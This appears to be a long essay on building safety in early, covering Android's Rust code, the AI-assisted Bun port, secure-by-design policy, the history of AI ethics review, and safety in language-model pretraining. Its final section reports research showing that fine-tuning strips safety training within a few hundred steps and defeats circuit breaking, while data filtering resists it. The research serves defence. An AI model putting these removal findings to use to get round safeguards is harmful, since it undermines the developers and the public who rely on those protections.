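Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. The Rust figure depends on a single flaw, which the team caught before release, and researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even if nine more flaws remain undiscovered, the Rust code would have about 1/500 as many per line as the C and C++.

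The early safeguard may also have saved time. In Google's data, Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared only Google's own Android developers, many of whom worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. However, teams may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it, and the figures leave out the cost of training people and connecting the two languages.

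Protections added late can also slow software down. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, used to run its QR code generator in a *sandbox*, a closed-off space that limits the damage a flaw can do. Programmers could remove the sandbox after they rewrote the generator in Rust, and Google says the generator then ran 20 times faster.

### Can AI make retrofits cheap?

Android's strategy assumes that rewriting old code is expensive. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory largely by hand, as in C, and Bun had long suffered from memory leaks and use-after-free crashes.

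*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and that porting it to Rust took 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or roughly 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. Hand rewrites often take much longer than planned because other people keep adding features to the old version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

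Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the Claude model that did the translation, so the company benefits if the story is impressive. But his account is unusually detailed. He first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and had it work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked at once on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and ran Bun's tests until they all passed.

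The port depended on those tests, which made more than a million checks. Because they were written in TypeScript, they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the Zig one. Many old programs have no comparable tests. The port also kept Bun's existing architecture, so its low price is weak evidence of what changing an architecture would cost.

By July the team had found and fixed 19 defects introduced by the port. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while the Rust version leaves the whole check out of the finished program. One feature depended on code inside such a check, so it stopped working. In another case, the port copied an old counting error from the Zig code. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of its memory, as a memory-safe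 language should.

The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, according to Sumner. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version used 609, although the team had also improved its tools for finding leaks. About 4 per cent of the Rust code was still marked unsafe, mostly where it connected to C and C++ libraries.

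The 11 days did not include preparing a release. The first stable version came out on August 20, fourteen weeks after the port was complete, and included many other changes (Bun, 2026). On October 10, Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced fixes for another 166 issues. That total covers the whole program, so it is not a count of mistakes made in the port.

No independent audit of the new code seems to have appeared. Outside opinion is divided, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the matter:

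- AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praises the careful procedure, and its writer admits to having favoured the switch to Rust from the start.
- Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says the main problem was the quality of Bun's code. Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he has a reason to defend the language, but his argument is a fair warning against giving Rust credit for every improvement.
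- Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 open proposals for changes. He is a developer who uses Bun, and he counted 15,800 changes by an automated account in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. This is some evidence of everyday reliability but weaker evidence of security, because users do not usually notice a vulnerability until somebody exploits it.

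The Bun port shows that AI can make one kind of retrofit much cheaper: translating a well-tested program into another language while keeping its structure. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the port, quotes a remark that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in and increasingly are not. If other projects can repeat the result, the choice of language will lock them in less than it did for most of this history. One port by the company that makes the model is not enough to establish that they can.

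AI also helps people find flaws, including people who want to exploit them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. An AI system discovered one flaw in remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. More disclosures can be good if fixes follow, but system owners now have less time to install them.

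Cybernews reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions that Google no longer supports, so they will not receive the November 2026 fix. AI can reduce the cost of writing a fix, but it does not help a phone whose maker has stopped sending updates.

### Secure by design as government policy

Governments have begun asking manufacturers to build in safeguards before release, an approach called *secure by design*. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance in which they urged software companies to take more responsibility for their customers' security. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary CISA pledge to work toward goals such as reducing default passwords and common types of vulnerabilities.

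American agencies have also promoted memory-safe languages. CISA and the FBI asked companies with older products in unsafe languages to publish a memory-safety plan by January 1, 2026, starting with the most exposed parts. This guidance is not binding, but it can influence buyers and engineers. Google (2025) mentioned CISA's and the NSA's support for Rust when explaining why it used the language for file sharing between Android phones and Apple devices.

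The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, which covers most products with digital parts. Manufacturers must consider security during design and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The act's original timetable required them to report vulnerabilities under active attack from September 2026 and to meet the main design rules from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A manufacturer that leaves security until later may now have to pay for some of the harm it used to pass on to customers.

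## Ethics review in computing and AI research, 1950 to today

The European Union's software rules apply to products on the market, but artificial intelligence had hardly any products for most of the twentieth century. Only researchers could have built in safeguards, and they would have had to act on forecasts of harm. Several prominent scientists made such forecasts from 1950 onwards, with little effect on the design of AI systems. Since the early 2000s, universities and conferences have tried to get researchers to consider consequences during their work. Researchers in the best-documented scheme were willing to continue with it, but nobody has shown that it prevented any harm.

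### Warnings from 1950 to 1976

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and then helped found *cybernetics*, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began writing and lecturing about the social and ethical effects of computers soon after the war. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), Wiener said he had decided to give the dangers "the greatest publicity".

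In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) hoped that machines would free people from drudgery but feared for the workers they would displace. He expected the demand for purely repetitive factory labour to end abruptly, but he was wrong about the timing, as American manufacturing employment kept growing, with interruptions, until 1979.

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) turned to the problem of control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began with a checkers program that IBM had developed. The program adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. A programmer could therefore write every instruction and still not understand the resulting strategy.

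Wiener worried that people would understand a fast machine's actions only after it was too late to stop them. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

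His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' scoring rules were wrong, the machine might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out its programmers' intentions. His argument describes his own program fairly but doesn't fully answer Wiener, whose factory owner suffers because the machine does exactly as instructed.

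*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes a 1951 lecture in which the British mathematician Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested in 1959 that a capable enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In 1965 he called this an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good opens the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

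In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he had not anticipated how much some people wanted to be fooled, and some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise.

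He wanted researchers to avoid speech recognition, among other applications. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *And finally …* lists his reasons: it might be too expensive even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and it could lead to machines for monitoring telephone calls. Speech recognition is now nearly free and provides captions for deaf people, who would have lost that benefit if researchers had followed his advice. His concern about surveillance was more accurate. Documents released by Edward Snowden indicate that the NSA has used speech recognition software to make recorded calls searchable.

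### Why the warnings had little effect

The simplest explanation is that early AI systems were too weak to do much harm. A checkers program, for example, could at worst lose a game. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in his standard textbook in 1994 because people in the field did not seem to be thinking about that question. "Probably it was just too far away," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

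The early critics also gave designers little practical guidance. Wiener stated a condition that a safe machine must meet but no method for meeting it, so even an AI researcher who agreed with his article would not have known what to do differently. Good hoped the machine itself would explain how to control it. Computer security specialists, by contrast, had a buildable design for a secure operating system by 1972, five years after they first described the problem publicly.

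In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a 2024 paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises on American computing research, Bliss, Butler and colleagues point out that academics win tenure and promotion through publications and grants. Neither rewards them much for describing what could go wrong. Research is usually a long way from any product, so researchers are tempted to think only of the benefits. Companies reward employees for writing code that helps their own team.

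Distance from the people affected adds to the problem. Bliss and colleagues note that the communities a system harms can often easily see harm that its developers cannot. Lenders, for example, introduced automated mortgage approval knowing how it could raise profits but not how it could make access to credit more unequal. Bliss and colleagues call many such effects "willfully unforeseen" because a proper analysis would have revealed them and nobody did one. The examples are plausible, but the paper includes no attempt to measure how many harms fall into this category.

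American universities set up ethics boards after abuses in medical research, to protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A computer scientist whose project used no human subjects usually had no ethics review.

### Should safety be part of competence?

Russell wanted to change what AI researchers regard as good work, so that they would treat alignment with human values as an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is an intrinsic part of fusion research. He did not want to regulate basic research, because he thought regulation would be infeasible and misdirected. FHI, a former research institute at Oxford, reproduced this argument from the online magazine *Edge*. Russell has made a similar comparison with civil engineering, where nobody treats building bridges that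 stay up as a separate speciality.

His reason is partly mathematical. A system whose objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a situation will often push the others to extreme values if this improves its score even slightly. A delivery company, for example, might score a scheduling program only on parcels delivered per day. If each hour of rest taken from drivers adds one delivery, the best schedule has no rest. The program is working correctly, but the company cares about its drivers' rest and left it out of the score.

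A researcher who accepts this can't leave the objective to someone else. In the Quanta interview, Russell described one approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what they seem to value. He also saw a commercial motive, since people would stop buying household robots if one cooked the cat because there was no food in the fridge.

The fusion comparison is weaker than it looks. Fusion fuel has to be extremely hot, and if it touches the reactor wall it cools and the reaction stops, so a researcher who neglects containment has no working experiment. But an AI system can work well enough to sell even with a badly chosen objective. The comparison fits everyday alignment, since customers have little use for an assistant that ignores what they ask, but it fits much less well when the harm falls on other people or appears years later.

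Bridges are a better comparison in some ways, because a bridge can carry traffic for years before a fault appears, but bridge builders learned their standards from centuries of collapses. In December 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm with a train on it, killing everyone aboard. Its designer had made no special allowance for wind. British authorities then set a wind-pressure standard, which engineers used to design the much stronger Forth Bridge.

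Designers also failed when they went beyond what past experience had tested. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was strong enough to resist the steady push of the wind, but it was unusually slender, and a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted it apart in November 1940. In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker observed that major bridge failures had occurred roughly thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940. Each time, designers had stretched a successful type of bridge until something that had not mattered before became critical. This explanation is sensible, though with only four cases the pattern could be a coincidence.

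Russell is right that a mature field should include safety in its idea of competence, but bridge building shows how slowly and painfully a field can learn to do this. AI researchers can learn from small failures as bridge builders did, but they cannot safely learn from the largest ones, as Wiener argued about the machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Governments first tried to deal with early uncertainty about a technology through *technology assessment*, in which experts forecast its effects before it was adopted. TU Delft's *Relevance of Design for Values* explains that this ran into the Collingridge dilemma, so assessors later raised social and moral questions with developers during development.

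The Socio-Technical Integration Research project, or STIR, tested this idea in laboratories. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University led it from 2009 with American government funding, after a trial in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. The project placed ten doctoral students, mostly from the social sciences and humanities, in twenty laboratories in ten countries, typically for about twelve weeks.

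Each visitor met regularly with a few scientists and asked about decisions they were making at the time. The questions followed a set pattern:

1. What decision or opportunity has come up?
2. What considerations bear on it?
3. What else could you do?
4. What might the result be, and for whom?

If a scientist was choosing a solvent, for example, the conversation might move from cost and purity to toxicity and waste. The visitors could not forbid anything. Fisher and his colleagues reported that some scientists changed their materials, waste disposal or experimental plans, and that the questions sometimes also helped the research.

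These are real changes in practice, and they came early enough to be easy to make. But the people who asked the questions also collected most of the evidence, and scientists who enjoy such conversations are more likely to volunteer. Many of the changes concerned the laboratory's own health and environmental practices, where the effects are immediate. It is harder to tell whether the method influenced the finished technology's effects on society. The original grant ended long ago, but researchers have continued to use the method in other laboratories.

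### The year of impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement on the possible consequences of the work. The statement did not count toward the page limit. Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics reviewers to examine.

Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the official guidance on broader impact statements was limited and allowed for theoretical papers whose authors saw no foreseeable effect on society. The researchers analysed a sample of 300 statements by theme, looking at which consequences authors mentioned, how specific and certain they were, and what remedies they recommended. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, but also about efficiency and robustness, which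 are technical goals that most papers would have discussed anyway.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. They concluded that a requirement to write these statements needs better incentives, clearer expectations and more openness about how reviewers use them.

*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) gives a longer list of weaknesses, including an unclear purpose, pressure from employers and the time the statements take away from other work. Timing was another weakness, because authors wrote their statements when they submitted their papers, usually after finishing the research. An author who discovered a serious problem then could describe it or withdraw the paper, but could no longer design the project differently.

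The separate statement was compulsory at NeurIPS for only one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, still in use in the mid-2020s, on which authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects or mark the question as not applicable. Other conferences adopted milder versions. In 2022 CVPR, a large computer vision conference, "strongly encouraged" authors to discuss consequences. The International Conference on Machine Learning has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs highlighting, and many papers use it word for word.

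### Ethics review before the money arrives

In 2020, Stanford University moved ethics review to the start of research projects and tied it to funding. Its Ethics and Society Review began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described the first year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021.

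Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the risks to society and what they will do about them. The institute first chooses proposals on their merits. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads the statements for the chosen projects. The panel can accept a statement or send it back with questions, and the researchers do not receive their money until they complete the process.

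The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It sent back roughly three in ten of the seed proposals for more work, some of them twice, and eventually supported them all. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, misuse, and data that left some groups out.

All 26 researchers who answered a survey afterwards said they would use the review again, and 15 of them (58 per cent) said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. People who depend on a funder may also be polite about its procedures, although it was easy to say that the review had made no difference, and many respondents said so.

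The review was still a condition of the institute's grants in the mid-2020s, and other Stanford funding programmes had adopted it. It has two advantages over the NeurIPS statements. The project is still easy to change, and the funder releases the money only after getting a satisfactory answer. But the review takes much more work per project, because professors have to read and discuss each one, and a conference with thousands of papers could hardly do the same.

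### The case for starting early

In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies argued in *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* for considering social and ethical questions across computing research. According to Andrews's summary of the report for HAI, the committee wanted researchers and their funders to anticipate social and ethical risks long before they have a product. It called for earlier contact with the people affected and with experts in social science and ethics. The committee thought that getting a design right at the start is much easier than fixing it later.

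Bliss and colleagues support a similar claim with a 2002 estimate from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that an error costs 30 times as much to correct after release as in the design phase. The test on 171 software projects is a good reason not to treat any such number as a general rule. Bliss and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that some harms cannot be undone.

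They also separate harms that people failed to foresee from harms nobody could have foreseen. MS-DOS, the operating system on IBM's early personal computers, was one of the single-user designs that became unsuitable once networks arrived. Self-driving cars might use less energy per mile but still raise total emissions if people travel more miles as a result.

An ethics panel is unlikely to catch every effect of this kind, but a careful default can limit the harm from those it misses. If a program collects personal data only from users who have agreed to it, a later break-in exposes less data, whatever method the intruder uses. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

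### Talk and outcomes

The NeurIPS studies analysed researchers' statements, and Stanford's evaluation relied mainly on researchers' own accounts. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without review to see which did more harm several years later. Such a study would be slow and difficult because serious harms are rare and most research never becomes a product.

Some smaller checks would be practical. Stanford could examine whether researchers kept the promises in their statements, and outside experts could compare project plans from before and after review without knowing which was which. These checks would show whether researchers acted on what they discussed in review, though they still would not measure harm.

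Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise much current AI safety work on related grounds, including audits and documentation that they call "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They think organisations need critics whose job is to look for the worst case. They cite one study in which a sociologist was especially valuable in this role, which is mildly encouraging for projects like STIR. But in experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate have had little effect when others could tell that they did not really disagree.

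Critics also need the power to influence decisions. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that it does not reargue this each time. By this standard, Stanford's panel, which can hold up a grant, is in a stronger position than a STIR visitor, who can only persuade, or a conference reviewer reading an impact statement.

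### Safety as a property of the whole system

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues more broadly that safety depends on the whole system of people, machines, rules and incentives in which a model is used. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) An accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned for. A model that scores well on tests for bias or harmful answers may still be unsafe in a particular hospital or vehicle.

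In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The system failed to recognise her in time, and prosecutors charged the driver who was supposed to supervise it. Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at staying alert when a machine does nearly all the work. A better model might have prevented this death, or a design that did not depend on a bored person reacting within seconds might have.

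Kroll and colleagues also argue that the dangers behind famous disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. The unheeded warning about operators before Three Mile Island fits this description. But important warnings look more obvious afterwards than they were, because investigators look hard for missed warnings after an accident and hardly anyone counts similar warnings at places where nothing went wrong.

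They reject the idea of risk "from AI" in itself and regard worries about hypothetical future systems as a distraction. Their evidence doesn't require a position that strong. They accept that tests of individual components are necessary, and the safety devices in nuclear weapons show how much a well-designed component can contribute to safety. Changing incentives and workplace culture is also slow, and they warn that nobody can install a safety culture like a piece of software.

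Developers can be concerned about bias when they design a system and still build a biased one. American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were concerned about bias, but they trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

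Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this in 2019 by examining records from a hospital already using the program. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which greatly reduced the bias. The developers had thought about the right problem early on, but they needed data from actual use to see where they had gone wrong, and the correction was then fairly simple.

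## Putting safety into language-model training earlier, 2022 to today

Language-model developers can catch some design mistakes before release, because they train a model in stages and can test it after each one. They have usually left most safety training to the last stage. Since 2023, researchers have trained small models from scratch to see whether safeguards work better if they come earlier. Early safeguards mostly do work better against dangerous knowledge, because teaching a model something it never learned takes much more effort than removing a safeguard added late. The best time to teach a model how to behave is less clear. In some experiments, starting later worked as well as starting early, or better.

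### Two stages of training

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model processes a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The usual measure of error is the *loss*:

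loss on one token = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Pretraining lowers the average loss over billions of tokens. The model learns grammar and many facts because both help with prediction.

A pretrained model continues text, so if someone types a complaint about a late parcel, it may add to the complaint instead of helping. *Post-training* turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, have people or other models compare its answers, and then adjust its weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Most safety training happens during post-training, including training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI described a process like this in 2022 and used it for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

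The second stage can use far less text than the first. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained experimental models on 550 billion tokens of general text, then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. About 7 per cent of those conversations concerned safety. Commercial developers use more varied post-training than this.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training came second largely for historical reasons. Early models were so limited that researchers mainly wanted to make them more capable. When the models' behaviour became a pressing concern, developers kept their existing training process and added safety training at the end.

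The order also has practical advantages. Developers can repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, which takes a lot of computing even for small models. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 processor hours. One pretrained model can also be the basis for several products with different rules. Developers who want to change the pretraining text must do it before they have seen how the model behaves, which is the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma.

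### The case that post-training is a retrofit

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety training after pretraining with the security that engineers added to internet routing. They argue that both add protection to a system built without it, and that gaps tend to remain. A language model accepts almost any text as input, so its safety training can cover only a tiny sample of what users might type.

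The comparison is only partly right. Post-training comes late in building a model, but it happens before release. Users of a new model therefore have its safeguards from the first day, while the internet's users waited decades for theirs.

Aydin and colleagues want to replace "model training" with what they call "model raising". They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a model takes in knowledge and values together from the first token:

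- A single narrator would present everything in the first person. Before the text of a novel, for example, the narrator might say that he is reading it today.
- The narrator would learn facts through experiences and conversations, such as a grandfather explaining forestry and the care of the land together.
- The material would run from simple to complex, with basic definitions of honesty long before hard cases in medicine or law.

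Aydin and colleagues hope this would make a model's values hard to remove without damaging its abilities. The proposal resembles inherent safety in reactors, a parallel they draw themselves. They say Chernobyl prompted the work on inherent safety, but that work had begun decades earlier.

They have not tested the idea and acknowledge several difficulties. Somebody would have to choose the values at the start, and customers might find the finished model harder to adapt. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so existing models would have to do it, and the new model would inherit its values from a model with conventional post-training. If the method worked, any mistakes in those values would be harder to correct, which is the kind of inflexibility Collingridge warned about.

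*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text, provides better evidence that post-training is a weak retrofit. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters ordinary pretraining and then safety training. When they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety, its rate of compliance with harmful requests nearly quadrupled.

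Deliberately removing safeguards is also quick. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards designed to resist it. One explanation is that later training leaves most of what a model has learned in place and mainly changes when the model uses it.

This weakness matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download and fine-tune such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps its weights private depends less on safeguards inside them, because it can control fine-tuning and screen the model's inputs and outputs.

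### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would still work after a model's weights were released. They removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter worked in two stages to limit the computing needed to check hundreds of millions of documents. A simple search first looked for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90 per cent of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then examined the rest and removed those it classified as too closely related to the threats. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the language model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the search had flagged, about 8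 per cent of the pretraining set.

The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

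The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics.

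Leaving a fact out of a model is a little like taking the removable core out of an early atomic bomb. It protects against every misuse that needs the missing part, including ones nobody predicted, until someone puts the part back. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle, because the biology collection and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

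Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the early and late safeguards worked better together than either did alone. None of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied information at the same time.

The team also tried adding false information about biological threats near the end of pretraining, hoping to make the true information harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

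Removing whole documents is crude, because a dangerous passage may be a few lines in an otherwise useful article. Models can also learn from small fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it acquired some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. One version let the model read the medical tokens but did not train it to predict them, and another replaced them with a blank marker.

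Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After they replaced the medical tokens in its training data with markers, it predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. These comparisons use the loss on medical text, which the method directly targets, so medical exam questions are a useful check. On two sets of these questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable decline in other subjects.

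### Teaching a model how to behave

Filtering training text is a less obvious remedy for rudeness, prejudice or willingness to help with a crime. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues made an early attempt to influence behaviour during pretraining, using models of around 100 million parameters. They scored the training text by human preferences and gave the models those scores as they learned. Maini and colleagues report that these models produced less toxic text than models that received similar training only after pretraining.

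Maini and colleagues then tried a much broader set of changes. They rated web text from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful and had a model rewrite the moderately harmful material to add context. One caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into short moral lessons.

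They added these changes one at a time. After the usual safety training and the same mathematics fine-tuning, the models complied with harmful requests at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
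| All of these, plus warning tags | About 8% |

The warning tags were special tokens that the researchers scattered through harmful passages. Once a model has learned to predict the tag, software can help it avoid harmful text by discarding any continuation that makes the tag likely.

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest this was because it had never seen harmful requests in pretraining and so had not learned how to respond to them. In their figures, the refusals reduced the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the moral lessons by 5.1, although they credit the moral lessons with the largest gain. Because each change was added to the previous ones, the table cannot show how well the lessons would have worked alone.

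The tags allow the most direct comparison between adding safety early and adding it late. When the researchers introduced tags only in post-training, the model still complied with about 30 per cent of harmful requests after the mathematics training, nearly four times the rate of the model that had seen tags throughout. Some of the difference may come from the amount of tagged text, since pretraining can include much more of it.

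### Why filtering helps in one case and hurts in the other

Removing text from the training data gave O'Brien and colleagues a durable safeguard, but it made Maini and colleagues' model slightly less safe. When O'Brien's team tested Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

Their explanation is that models acquire knowledge and conduct differently in pretraining. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that was not trained on them is unlikely to guess it. But ordinary language skills are enough for a model to be insulting or to try to follow a harmful instruction. Removing examples of bad conduct therefore leaves the ability in place, and may also remove material that could have taught the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

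A language model probably can't perform a complicated task if the necessary instructions are left out of its training data, but leaving out instructions won't prevent behavior that doesn't require them, such as rudeness.

O'Brien and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and it fits the other evidence fairly well. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, though the researchers had worried that a model without medical knowledge might not recognise such questions well enough to refuse them. Earlier researchers had found that filtering out toxic text could make suitable refusals harder to teach.

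Many real dangers depend on both a model's knowledge and its conduct. The model must be both able and willing to give harmful instructions, so a developer can work on either one. If both safeguards are well built and one fails, the other may still prevent harm.

### When should the training start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety interventions began during pretraining, which none of the experiments above did. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text, using Maini and colleagues' rewritten text, refusals and tags.

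One model had this material from the start. Two others were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining (120 or 360 billion tokens) and then switched. A fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. The two that switched therefore had one safeguard, filtering, from the start and gained others later.

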